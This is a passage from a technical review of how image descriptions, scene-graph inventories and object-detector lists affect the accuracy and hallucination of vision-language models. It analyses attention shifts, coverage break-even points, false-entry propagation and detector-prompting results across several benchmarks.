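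The control that used a description of another image lowered the score by only 2.7 points, even though such a description would hardly ever mention the small object in question. Evidently, leaving the object out spoils an answer only when the text also reads like a description of the image being asked about.

This fits two explanations. Li and Zhang argue that a relevant description draws attention away from the image, so the model no longer attends to the region it needs. The model may instead treat anything missing from the description as absent from the image, which would also explain the extra missed objects on POPE. Counting how many of the broken answers were false "no" answers could test this second explanation, but Li and Zhang report only overall accuracy for GD-Probe.

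### Attention moves from the image to the text

Li and Zhang tested their explanation by measuring the attention from the answer token to each part of the input, averaged over the upper third of the model's layers.

| Share of attention (%) | InternVL2-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| On the image, without a description | 62.4 | 58.0 |
| On the image, with a description | 47.1 | 43.5 |
| On the description | 22.3 | 26.1 |

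In both models, about a quarter of the attention on the image moved to the description. The rest of the attention on the description came from other text, such as the question.

The remaining attention to the image also shifted. Li and Zhang calculated how much of it fell on the object in question:

target share = attention on the object's region / attention on the whole image

On detail questions, the target's share of image attention fell by 14.6 percentage points for InternVL2 and 16.9 for Qwen. On scene questions, it fell by only 3.8 and 4.5. The image as a whole also received less attention, which compounds the loss. Suppose a small object had 30% of InternVL2's image attention before the description was added. The image received 62.4% of all attention at that point, so the object would have had about 19%. Afterward, the object would have 15.4% of the image's 47.1%, or about 7% of all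 attention. The lower and middle layers showed the same pattern with smaller drops, and accuracy tended to fall more on questions where the target lost more attention.

In an experiment on 1,000 MSCOCO images, *CAST* (2026) found that asking a model for a caption raised attention to the image in 65.92% of its attention heads, while other questions about the image had no comparable effect. A model may therefore attend more to the image while describing it, but less when it answers the question with the finished description already in its context.

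Attention measurements show only a correlation, so Li and Zhang also changed the attention directly. At the answer step, they divided the weight on every token of the description by a factor γ, then rescaled all the weights to add up to one. With Qwen's average attention shares and a factor of 2, the description's share would drop from 26% to 15% and the image's would rise from 43.5% to 50%. As γ increased, detail accuracy rose steadily, while scene accuracy hardly changed. At the best setting, the four models averaged 72.5% on detail questions, which more than recovered the loss, and 70.3% on scene questions. These averages are somewhat inflated because they come from the best setting.

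This is good evidence that attention to the description causes many of the detail errors, but weaker evidence that the models had stopped attending to the image. Attention weights must add up to one, so raising attention to the image also reduces the influence of the text. If the problem were that the model treated the description as complete, reducing the description's influence would help just as much.

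The steady scene accuracy is also puzzling. If the answer token gets useful facts by attending to the description, reducing that attention should remove some of the gain. Perhaps the reduced attention is still enough, or perhaps the facts reach the answer indirectly, through other tokens that have already attended to the description.

### Coverage decides the direction

Li and Zhang counted a question as covered if the description mentioned the thing the question was about, allowing for synonyms. In one example, the description of a bathroom mentions a large mirror, the sink, a person taking a photo, some toiletries and a small black box, but omits a potted plant, a second mirror, a desk sign, a painting, a stool and the person's yellow clothes. In general, the smaller an object was, the more often the descriptions omitted it.

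They then split each kind of question by coverage. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, when the model had the description, with the number of questions in parentheses.

| | Scene, covered | Scene, omitted | Detail, covered | Detail, omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | +6.8 (362) | −5.4 (63) | +6.2 (102) | −11.0 (323) |
| InternVL3-8B | +7.4 (371) | −4.8 (54) | +6.9 (104) | −10.0 (321) |
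| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +6.1 (353) | −6.2 (72) | +5.7 (92) | −12.0 (333) |
| Reasoning-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +5.9 (359) | −6.9 (66) | +5.4 (105) | −14.5 (320) |

Descriptions helped with both kinds of question when they included what the question asked about, and hurt when they left it out. Omissions hurt about twice as much on detail questions, presumably because the answers depend on one small region of the image.

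The two middle columns matter most because they separate coverage from the kind of question, but they contain few questions. A gain of 5.7 points on 92 questions is a net gain of about five answers, and the losses on omitted scene questions amount to three to five answers per model. The figures also can't be exact. Because the models answer deterministically, a group of 92 questions can improve by five answers (5.4 points) or six (6.5 points), but not by 5.7 points. At most three of the 16 changes in the table match a whole number of questions. The totals do agree with the overall results on GD-Probe, so the general pattern may still be right.

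Coverage may also not be the cause, because a model is more likely to mention objects it recognizes clearly. The objects it omits may be the ones it was least confident about, and any relevant text might have changed its answers about those more easily. A cleaner experiment would add or remove a single sentence about the object and leave the rest of the description unchanged.

Osaka and colleagues did something close to this when they left the colors out of a list of objects and asked for a color count. But they had also blocked some of the attention to the image, so their result shows only that omissions matter when the model has to rely on text. It doesn't show that an omission overrides an image the model can still see. A much older system, described in *Textually Enriched Neural Module Networks for Visual Question Answering* (2018), showed a similar dependence on text. Generated captions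 improved its test-set results by 1.2%, mostly when they were relevant to the question, and the system failed when they were not.

Coverage probably doesn't explain the whole loss on HallusionBench. Li and Zhang treat that loss as the net result of gains on scenes and losses on details. But InternVL3 lost 6.8 points there and the reasoning-tuned Qwen lost 9.9, slightly more than the 5.9 and 9.6 points they lost on GD-Probe's detail questions. Gains on scenes should have made the HallusionBench losses smaller than that. Either almost every HallusionBench question behaves like a detail question, or something else also lowered the scores, such as false descriptions of charts.

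### How much coverage an inventory needs

The table makes it possible to estimate when a description is worth having. Let *c* be the share of questions it covers, *g* the gain on covered questions and *l* the loss on omitted ones. The average change in accuracy is

change = *c* × *g* − (1 − *c*) × *l*

which is zero when

*c* = *l* / (*g* + *l*)

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the break-even coverage on detail questions is 12.0 / (5.7 + 12.0), or about 68%, but its descriptions covered only 92 of the 425 questions, or 22%. On scene questions, the break-even coverage is 6.2 / (6.1 + 6.2), or about 50%, and the descriptions covered 83%.

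| | Scene: coverage needed | Scene: actual coverage | Detail: coverage needed | Detail: actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 44% | 85% | 64% | 24% |
| InternVL3-8B | 39% | 87% | 59% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50% | 83% | 68% | 22% |
| Reasoning-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54% | 84% | 73% | 25% |

None of the models was close to its break-even point on detail questions, though the exact points are uncertain because they depend on so few covered questions. If Qwen's net gain had been two answers instead of about five, it would have needed about 85% coverage to break even. With a net gain of ten, it would have needed about 52%, which is still more than twice what its descriptions achieved.

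### Whether newer models write fuller descriptions

Li and Zhang tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on photographs from MSCOCO, and the descriptions in their control experiment were 56 tokens long. Current models write much longer descriptions. In *CapProbe*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to describe 346 varied images in detail. A language model that couldn't see the images then tried to answer about 74 multiple-choice questions per image from the description. It could decline if the description didn't contain enough information, and the researchers counted a question as covered if the model answered it.

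| | Coverage (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.4 | 173 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5 | 222 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3 | 349 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 409 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7 | 561 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro exceeded 68%, and helping to write the questions may have given it an advantage. The questions cover objects and background areas of all sizes, so coverage of small objects alone could well be lower. But the 68% comes from a much weaker model, and a newer model's answers may suffer less when its description omits something. The comparison shows that a long, general description by a good model still leaves out a lot, but not whether the omissions would hurt that model's answers.

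Longer descriptions might also draw more of the model's attention away from the image. The break-even calculation doesn't include this effect because it uses fixed gains and losses.

Asking for specific categories is another way to get a fuller description. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a prompt close to an inventory request, listing aspects to describe such as which objects are present and what color they are. But it recommends "Describe this image in detail" as the default because that prompt balances performance well against length, which suggests that listing the categories didn't make a large difference. When a text-only model had to answer from descriptions instead of the image, accuracy dropped by 9.2% to 16.4% even for strong proprietary models.

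### Whether knowing the question would reverse the loss

A question-conditioned inventory should have much better coverage, which could approach 100%. If the user asks whether there is a stool in the bathroom, the model can list the stool or note that it can't see one, and either entry covers the question.

But accuracy wouldn't necessarily rise by the 5.7 points that Qwen gained on covered detail questions, because the covered objects in GD-Probe were ones the model had mentioned without being asked about them. An entry for the stool would mostly be the direct answer written down early, so it would probably be wrong whenever the direct answer was wrong. Conditioning the inventory on the question should therefore prevent most of the loss from omissions but add little accuracy on simple questions about one object. It could help more when an answer depends on several objects or their relations,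 because the model would have to keep track of more facts.

*QG-CoC* (Kao, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of this, though it measured accuracy rather than hallucination. It compared image descriptions written with and without the question, and the model could still see the images when it answered. On two benchmarks with several images per question, all three models were more accurate with the question-guided descriptions, but by only 0.4 to 2.0 points.

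Their results on ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, are more relevant here because general descriptions lowered accuracy for every model.

| Change in ScienceQA accuracy from the direct answer (points) | General description | Question-guided description |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −2.8 | −1.4 |
| Mantis-idefics2-8B | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | −2.7 | +0.1 |
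| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Question-guided descriptions removed between two fifths and all of the loss for the three models with sizable losses, but gave none of them a real gain. This is roughly what one would expect if knowing the question mainly prevents omissions. However, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the descriptions for the three open models, so only the last two rows show models using their own descriptions. Across all five models and five tests, question-guided descriptions beat general ones in 15 of 25 comparisons, which is not a convincing advantage.

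Testing without the image shows more clearly what the text itself contains. *VideoMultiAgents* (2025) had a system answer questions about videos from descriptions alone. Accuracy was 74.8% with general descriptions by GPT-4o and 77.0% with descriptions written for the question. The model that wrote the question-specific descriptions was also given the answer choices, so some of the gain may come from descriptions that hint at the answer the model would have chosen.

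Kao and colleagues got better results by splitting the task further. Their full method breaks the question into smaller ones, describes the images separately for each, answers each one, and combines the answers. On ScienceQA, it matched direct answering for LLaVA-OneVision and beat it by 0.2 to 3.5 points for the other models. It did worse than direct answering in only two of the 25 combinations of model and test. Better coverage may partly explain these results, but so may the smaller questions. A method that split up the question without a separate description step did nearly as well or slightly better in several cases.

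## False entries in the inventory and how they reach the answer

An inventory entry that is relevant to the question helps only if it is true. The harm from false entries depends on how many the model writes and how closely its answers follow them.

### How accurate model-written scene graphs are

Published scores for general-purpose models on generating scene graphs are very low. In *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked models for scene graphs of images from VG150, a version of Visual Genome with 150 kinds of object and 50 kinds of relation. The prompt listed all of these kinds. GPT-4o's graphs contained 0.00% of the annotated relations, Gemini 1.5 Flash's 0.10% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 0.07%.

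GPT-4o scored zero because of the matching rule, though it can tell that a cup is on a table. A triplet counts only if all three labels match the annotation exactly and the model gives pixel coordinates for a box around each object. The area each box shares with the annotated box must be at least half of the total area the two cover. GPT-4o also scored 0.00 on object detection, which requires the same overlap, so it failed even when relations weren't scored. Chen, Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to hidden image processing in commercial systems. For example, a model that measured coordinates on a resized copy of the image could miss every box while naming every object correctly.

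*SceneGraphVLM* tested newer models and reported false entries and omissions separately. The table covers its test on PSG, a dataset of still photographs. Precision is the share of listed items that match an annotated one, and recall is the share of annotated items that the model listed. Strict matching requires identical labels. Soft matching uses a small language model to judge whether two labels, such as "person" and "man", mean the same thing in context. Both require the bounding boxes to overlap.

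| Scores on PSG (%) | Object precision | Object recall | Relation precision | Relation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash, strict | 31.2 | 30.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Gemini-3-flash, soft | 49.7 | 50.9 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, strict | 23.4 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, soft | 32.5 | 24.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| SceneGraphVLM (trained on PSG), soft | 69.0 | 61.1 | 37.2 | 24.1 |

Differences in vocabulary explain a good part of the object errors, since soft matching raises Gemini's object precision by 18.5 points. Even with soft matching, half of the objects Gemini lists match no annotated object. Some of these are probably hallucinations, but others will be real objects that have badly placed boxes or that the annotators skipped.

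Annotators skip relations even more often. *Synthetic Visual Genome* (Park, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that PSG averages 11.2 objects and 5.7 relations per image. Eleven objects form 110 ordered pairs, so the annotators labeled roughly one pair in twenty. If a model writes "cup, beside, lamp" and nobody annotated that pair, the entry counts as false even if it is true. The relation precision in the table is therefore a lower limit.

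Object errors also lower the relation scores, because a triplet fails if either of its objects fails to match. If 31.2% of Gemini's objects match and the matches are independent, both objects in a triplet will match about 9.7% of the time. Gemini's strict relation precision was slightly higher, at 11.6%. Failed object matches could therefore account for nearly all of the low score, so it is weak evidence of how often Gemini gets the relation itself wrong. With soft matching, the same calculation gives 24.7%, but the actual precision was 15.6%, so wrong and unannotated relations could account for more of the failures.

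The small model trained on PSG does much better, partly because it learned how PSG's annotators label images. When Chen, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on PSG, its relation recall on that dataset rose from 3.2% to about 25%. When they trained it instead on VG150, which has the same task but different annotators, its recall on PSG was 3.0%. A model can therefore score low because it describes the picture differently from the annotators, even if its description is correct.

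The PSG images are stills, so video doesn't explain the low scores either. In a separate video test, *SceneGraphVLM* gave models a correct graph of the previous frame, and Gemini's overall score was 0.419, compared with 0.204 on still images, both with strict matching. Successive frames are so similar that the earlier graph already contains much of the answer. When the specially trained model used its own graph of the previous frame instead, its score fell from 0.688 to 0.365. Part of that drop must come from no longer having the correct graph, but part probably comes from errors that the model copied from one frame to the next.

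Park and colleagues warn that GPT-4 hallucinates and misplaces objects when it writes a scene graph from scratch. They give an example but no error rate. They therefore had GPT-4V add relations only between objects that people had already annotated, and they filtered the results afterward.

None of these tests scores attributes. Judging by results on FIHA's yes/no questions, a model probably lists attributes less accurately than objects but more accurately than relations. The scene-graph tests also don't give a believable error rate for an ordinary inventory without bounding boxes. For objects, CHAIR gives a better estimate because it ignores location and accepts synonyms.

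### Why longer lists contain more errors

Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, gave 12 models 25 instructions for describing 256 photographs. CHAIR scores rose almost linearly with the average length of the descriptions. The wording of the instruction mattered mainly because it changed the length. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

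A straight line in CHAIR means that the late entries are worse than the score suggests, because CHAIR averages over the whole text. Suppose that the share of invented objects in a text of *n* words is *a* + *bn*, and that the text mentions objects at a steady pace. The number of invented objects is then proportional to *n*(*a* + *bn*). The share among newly added objects is the slope of that curve:

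error rate of the latest entries = *a* + 2*bn*

The lines that Wei and colleagues fitted give these rates:

| Invented objects (%) | Whole 100-word description | Objects added around the 100th word |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 17.9 | 35.3 |
| LLaVA | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 8.0 | 12.6 |

This assumes that a long description is a short one with more added at the end, which is only roughly true. On that assumption, the last few objects in an mPLUG-Owl2 description would be about twice as likely to be hallucinated as the average one.

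Length itself may not cause the hallucinations in longer responses. Zheng, Qian and colleagues confirmed on 500 photographs that invented objects cluster toward the end of a response (*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*). They also put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. The invented objects then appeared earlier in the response, and earlier still when the prompt contained more sentences. Cropping the picture to about a third of its area had a similar effect.

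Their explanation is that the model runs out of objects it can recognize but keeps writing to produce a complete description, so it adds objects that usually appear in such a scene. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it measured where the invented objects appeared, not how many there were. If the explanation is right, requiring a fixed number of entries is risky, since a model prompted to list fifteen objects on a desk that holds six may well invent some of the other nine.

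Many of these errors also recur when the prompt changes. When Zheng and colleagues used five different prompts for each image, about 70% of the false mentions named an object that appeared in at least two of the five responses. A second inventory may therefore repeat the same false entry.

Listing also requires a model to identify several objects in one response. In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) marked five objects in each image with boxes and had models choose the name of each from 50 options. The models named all five objects in a single response in one condition and one at a time in another. The table shows results for randomly chosen objects in images from the training splits of the source datasets.

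| Correct names (%) | Five at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 31.3 | 35.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 31.5 | 43.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 40.0 | 55.1 |
| MiniCPM-V | 34.8 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4V | 53.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 60.8 |

Listing several objects does not necessarily make a current model less accurate. Chen, Ma and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more when they deal with several objects at once, but while this holds for the LLaVA models, it barely holds for GPT-4V. MiniCPM-V and GPT-4o, the strongest model in the table, did better with five at once, perhaps because they used each object as a clue to the others.

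Earlier entries can also affect later ones. In another condition, the researchers replaced the model's previous entries with the correct names before it wrote the next one. When all five objects were of the same kind, this raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy from 67.3% to 92.2%. When all five were different, accuracy rose only from 11.2% to 12.4%, and for the 34B model it fell from 33.9% to 25.3%. The correct entries seem to have helped mainly by giving the model a pattern to continue. Continuing a pattern could also spread a wrong entry, or lead a model that has written "cup" three times to call a bowl a cup. Chen, Ma and colleagues noticed more mistakes when a new kind of object followed several identical ones.

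A longer list omits less, but much of what it adds may be worthless. Chen, Wu and colleagues trained a model called R1-SGG to include as many annotated relations as possible. In *SceneGraphVLM*'s comparison on PSG, R1-SGG included 36.4% of the annotated relations, but only 10.5% of the relations it listed matched an annotation. SceneGraphVLM, whose training also penalized unmatched entries, included 21.7%, and 33.8% of its relations matched.

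*SceneGraphVLM* isolates the effect of those penalties in an experiment on video frames. Training that rewarded recall gave a relation precision of 18.3% and a recall of 20.8%. Adding rewards for precision and penalties for unmatched entries raised precision to 29.5%, while recall fell only slightly, to 20.2%. The model could therefore drop many doubtful relations with almost no loss of coverage. Asking for a short list in the prompt might have a similar effect, but the improvement here required extra training.

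### From a false entry to a false answer

A false entry does no harm if the model ignores it and answers from the image. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do this in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*. In their preliminary experiment, which is the closest to a self-made inventory, they had GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 describe images in detail. They then looked for a false claim in each description and asked a question about it, with and without the description. Of the questions the models answered correctly without the description, more than 59% got an answer that repeated the false claim when the description was included.

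For the main experiment, they planted the false claims themselves:

1. They took a question and its correct answer from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs.
2. ChatGPT wrote a false answer and changed the human-written notes on the image to agree with it.
3. ChatGPT turned those notes into a detailed description that implied the false answer.
4. The researchers inserted the description into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and then asked the question.

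This produced 4,973 conversations. The flip rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly when asked alone but answered with the planted falsehood after the description. Zhong and colleagues also tested the open models under two other conditions, one with a true description and one with an exchange unrelated to the details of the image.

| | Question alone (%) | After a true description (%) | After an irrelevant exchange (%) | After a false description (%) | Flip rate (%) |
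|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 89.3 | 65.4 | 15.0 | 78.2 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 93.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 | 93.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9 | 87.8 | 74.6 | 20.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4V | 60.5 | not tested | not tested | 52.0 | 23.3 |

All the open models lost at least 31 points after a false description, and the larger versions generally did no better than the smaller ones. The irrelevant exchange lowered scores much less, so the extra text alone can't explain the loss. The gains from true descriptions come from the same reliance on text, which suggests that a model can't easily benefit from an accurate inventory without also being vulnerable to a false one.

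GPT-4V lost only 8.5 points, and some of its responses corrected the description before answering. It also refused about 12% of the questions when they came without a description, which lowered its starting score. All the models are from 2023, so the flip rates are not estimates for current models.

Claims about invented objects misled the models almost every time, but false relations misled them less often. This is a concern for inventories because long lists tend to contain invented objects. However, the planted descriptions were a harsher test than a typical inventory, since ChatGPT had rewritten the whole text to support the falsehood and every question was about that falsehood.

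Telling the model to look at the image didn't help. When Zhong and colleagues added "Please answer the question based on the given image" to the question, the flip rate rose from 78.2% to 79.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and also rose slightly for the other two models they tried. An inventory prompt that says to follow the image wherever it disagrees with the inventory may therefore not help either, though a stronger model may follow the instruction better.

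A change to decoding worked better. Their method, Residual Visual Decoding, scores each possible next token twice, once with the conversation and once with only the image and the current question. It then mixes the two:

new score = α × score without the conversation + (1 − α) × score with it

The weight α is larger when removing the image would change the model's prediction more, a sign that the question depends on the image. The method cut LLaVA-1.5's flip rate to 53.5% and raised its accuracy from 15.0% to 32.8%, still less than half the model's accuracy on the question alone. It cut mPLUG-Owl2's flip rate from 86.6% to 39.2%. When α is 1, the model answers as if there were no description, so the method limits the harm by partly removing the description's influence.

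### How false text overrides what the model sees

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that models can accept a false object count in a prompt even when they can count the objects correctly. The researchers tested LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B. For each model, they kept only the images for which it had given the right count, then asked it to describe one to five more objects than there were, such as four waterlilies in a picture of three.

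With two to four objects in the picture, the models usually stated the true count, but they followed the wrong count in the prompt in about 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. With more than four objects, they followed the prompt in up to 80% or 90% of cases, no matter how wrong its count was. In one example, a model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

Confidence seems to be part of the reason. When asked for the count directly, the models gave the right number a high probability for up to four objects and a lower probability for more. The correlation between a model's initial probabilities and its tendency to follow the prompt was moderate for Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro (0.37 and 0.46) but only 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision. If the pattern extends to inventories, a model is least likely to overrule a false entry when it can't see something clearly, which is also when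 it is most likely to write one.

The researchers traced much of the effect to a few attention heads. They replaced the output of three heads in Qwen2-VL, and ten in each of the other models, with an average value that carried no information about the particular prompt.

| Responses that followed the false count (%) | Before | After disabling the selected heads | After disabling random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
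| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6 | 1.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5 | 3.2 | 54.6 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | 10.2 | 58.3 |

The models then gave the true count in 71–78% of cases, up from 31–46%. Disabling the same heads also reduced the copying of false colors by up to 94% and hardly changed POPE accuracy. The two most important heads were the same in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which share a language model but have different vision encoders. The copying therefore appears to come from the language model, and better vision alone might not stop it.

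In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, however, the false number came from the user. A model may defer to a user's instruction more than to a list it wrote itself, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same attention heads copy from an inventory.

False assumptions in the question can also get into the inventory. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) introduces HalluScope, a test that asks four questions about each image. For a baseball scene with no cap in it, the model has to say whether there is a bat (present), a statue (absent and unlikely) and a cap (absent but likely). The fourth question asks what logo is on the batter's cap, and the model gets credit only if it rejects the assumption that there is a cap.

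| Correct responses (%) | Present object | Unlikely absent object | Likely absent object | Likely absent object, assumed in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1 | 95.2 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

Qwen2-VL correctly denied 85.3% of the likely but absent objects when asked about them directly, but rejected only 58.0% when the question assumed they were present. In at least 27% of the images, then, it accepted a false assumption about an object it had denied when asked directly. The problem persists but is smaller in the newer Qwen3-VL, which rejected 81.6% of the false assumptions.

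Khayatan and colleagues didn't test inventories, but their results strengthen the concern that a question-conditioned inventory will list an object just because the question mentions it. As the last two columns show, the models did much better when asked whether an object was present. This gives some support for having the inventory mark objects that the question mentions but the image doesn't show as "not visible".

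The researchers also trained models to prefer answers that reject such assumptions. This raised LLaVA-1.5's score on the fourth question from 5.9% to as much as 84.7%, but lowered its recognition of objects that were present from 94.9% to 84.3%. Self-made descriptions also led to fewer invented objects but more missed ones on POPE.

### False entries and omissions compared

Omissions are almost certainly more common than false entries, at least in general descriptions. The descriptions that Li and Zhang tested left out about three quarters of the small objects in question, and even the fullest descriptions in *CapProbe* failed to cover about a quarter of the questions. Wei and colleagues' fitted lines imply that roughly 8% to 18% of the objects mentioned by three older models in a 100-word description were invented. These percentages are shares of different things, but the gap is wide. *SceneGraphVLM*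 measured both kinds of error on the same graphs and found them about equally common for Gemini's objects. That comparison is less useful because a badly placed box counts as both a false entry and an omission.

A false entry lowers accuracy far more when it concerns the thing the question asks about. A planted falsehood lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 56 points. In Li and Zhang's experiment, a description that omitted the small object being asked about lowered accuracy by about 12 points on average.

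Which error costs more overall depends on how often each one affects a question. Let *e* be the share of questions for which the inventory contains a relevant false entry, and *o* the share for which it omits the subject. If the losses were 56 and 12 points, false entries would do more total damage when

*e* × 56 > *o* × 12

or when they affect more than about a fifth as many questions as omissions do. For the small objects, where *o* was about 76%, *e* would have to exceed 16%. A general description seems unlikely to make a false claim about the very object in question that often, so omissions probably spoil more answers about details. In a question-conditioned inventory, *o* should be close to zero, and false entries become the main danger.

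These experiments measured the losses from planted falsehoods and from omissions on different models, with different kinds of question. The gap between the two losses may be large only for weak models. GPT-4V lost 8.5 points to planted falsehoods, less than the smaller models lost to omissions.

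## Using a detector or a check to correct the inventory

False text misled older models even when they were told to rely on the image, so correcting the inventory before the model answers may work better. A specialized vision model can write the inventory or check the one the vision-language model wrote.

### A list from a detector

An object detector is a small model that finds and labels the objects in a picture but can't answer questions about them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Evidence Prompting Mitigates Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, used one to write the inventory. Their method, visual evidence prompting, has three steps:

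1. A detector called DETR lists the objects it finds, and a program merges objects of the same kind into counts, such as "3 dogs, 1 cat". For relation questions, a scene-graph model called RelTR supplies triplets such as "man on surfboard".
2. The program puts the list into the sentence "You can see … in the image" and adds the question.
3. The vision-language model answers with both this text and the original image in view.

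For the desk photograph from the earlier example, the prompt might begin "You can see 2 cups, 2 books, 1 laptop, 1 chair in the image". DETR detects only the 80 kinds of object labeled in MSCOCO, so it would leave out the coat and the window. It also lists no attributes, so the text wouldn't help the model identify which cup is empty.

Li and colleagues tested 11 models on POPE's adversarial questions, AMBER's yes/no questions and RPE, a set they built from Visual Genome with 2,400 yes/no questions about relations. Newer models have replaced all 11, so the gains may not carry over to current ones.

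| Accuracy without and with the list (%) | POPE, adversarial | AMBER | RPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.23 → 87.43 | 71.02 → 75.28 | 61.92 → 68.00 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 85.60 → 90.43 | 74.17 → 79.55 | 73.61 → 73.25 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 82.33 → 88.17 | 80.80 → 80.26 | 64.08 → 75.99 |
| GPT-4V | 82.21 → 86.41 | 85.50 → 86.73 | 75.56 → 76.05 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.40 → 87.50 | 75.91 → 78.64 | 69.57 → 70.57 |

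The list improved every model's score on POPE, by 2.8 to 12.1 points. On AMBER and RPE it helped all but one model, though some gains were tiny.

The POPE results give accuracy but not recall, so the false-yes and miss rates can't be calculated directly. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose by 2.6 points on random questions, 5.0 on popular ones and 7.2 on adversarial ones. POPE asks about the same present objects in all three groups, so the larger gains on popular and adversarial questions must come from absent objects. The false-yes rate therefore fell by about 9 points more on adversarial questions than on random ones. A list that names a laptop but no keyboard seems to stop the model from answering that there is a keyboard too.

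Results on AMBER were similar. LLaVA-1.5's false-yes rate on the existence questions fell from 29.8% to 20.7%. Its accuracy on number questions rose by 12.0 points, since the list contains counts, but its accuracy on questions about an object's state rose by only 1.2 points. LLaVA-1.6 had the largest gain on AMBER's relation questions, from 41.2% to 67.4%. But random guessing would score 50%, so much of that gain may come from correcting a bias toward one answer.

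In free descriptions, the list lowered LLaVA-1.5's share of invented objects from 8.07% to 6.78%. GPT-4o judged the descriptions written with the list to be more correct but slightly less detailed, so shorter texts may explain some of the improvement. One of the 11 models, Qwen-VL-Max, invented more objects with the list than without it.

### Wrong lists and ignored lists

In an analysis of LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, the detector's list was wrong for 6.27% of the questions. Without the list, the model answered about half of these correctly (3.30% of all questions). With the wrong list, it kept the right answer on 1.83% of all questions and lost it on 1.47%, so the wrong lists overturned about 45% of these correct answers. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. The 45% is lower than the 78% flip rate that Zhong and colleagues found for the same model, but their planted falsehoods were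 a harsher test. Wrong lists did little damage mainly because they were rare.

Li and colleagues sorted the remaining wrong answers by hand. In 58% of them, the list was right but the model's answer did not follow it. Another 29% were due to errors in POPE's labels. The detector missed an inconspicuous object in 8% and reported a nonexistent one in 3%.

The wording of the prompt changed how well LLaVA-1.5 used the list:

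| Prompt | POPE, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 80.23 |
| An irrelevant sentence about the weather, then the question | 78.20 |
| Question, then "Let's think step by step" | 83.05 |
| List, then question | 87.43 |
| List, then question, then "Let's think step by step" | 89.57 |
| List, then question, with permission to ignore an irrelevant list | 89.97 |

The irrelevant sentence shows that extra text alone doesn't help, and plain step-by-step prompting improved results less than half as much as the list did. The best prompt told the model to use both the image and the list, and to answer on its own if the list contained nothing relevant. This instruction is easy to add to any inventory prompt, though the researchers tested it only with a detector's lists.

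Li and colleagues also kept the correct list but replaced the photograph with a random one. LLaVA-1.5 still scored 80.40%, about what it scored with the right photograph and no list, whereas LLaVA-1.6 fell from 89.43% to 69.30%. They reasonably conclude that the models combine text and image, though for LLaVA-1.5 a correct list was evidently about as useful as the image.

### Whether the detector's labels explain the gain

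POPE offers nearly ideal conditions for this method because its MSCOCO questions ask about the same 80 kinds of object that DETR can name. The list was correct for 93.73% of the questions in the analysis above. If that means it agreed with POPE's label for the object asked about, a program that searched the list for the object's name would have scored about 94%. LLaVA-1.5 scored 87% with the same list, so on this test it was less accurate than the detector alone.

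The detector may have been trained on some of the test photographs. The public version of DETR was trained on MSCOCO's 2017 training set, which includes most of the 2014 validation photographs, and POPE takes its images from that validation set. Li and colleagues state that the small models' training data doesn't overlap with the tests, which is hard to reconcile with DETR's training set unless they retrained the detector. RPE may similarly favor RelTR, because RPE's relations come from Visual Genome, the usual training data for scene-graph models.

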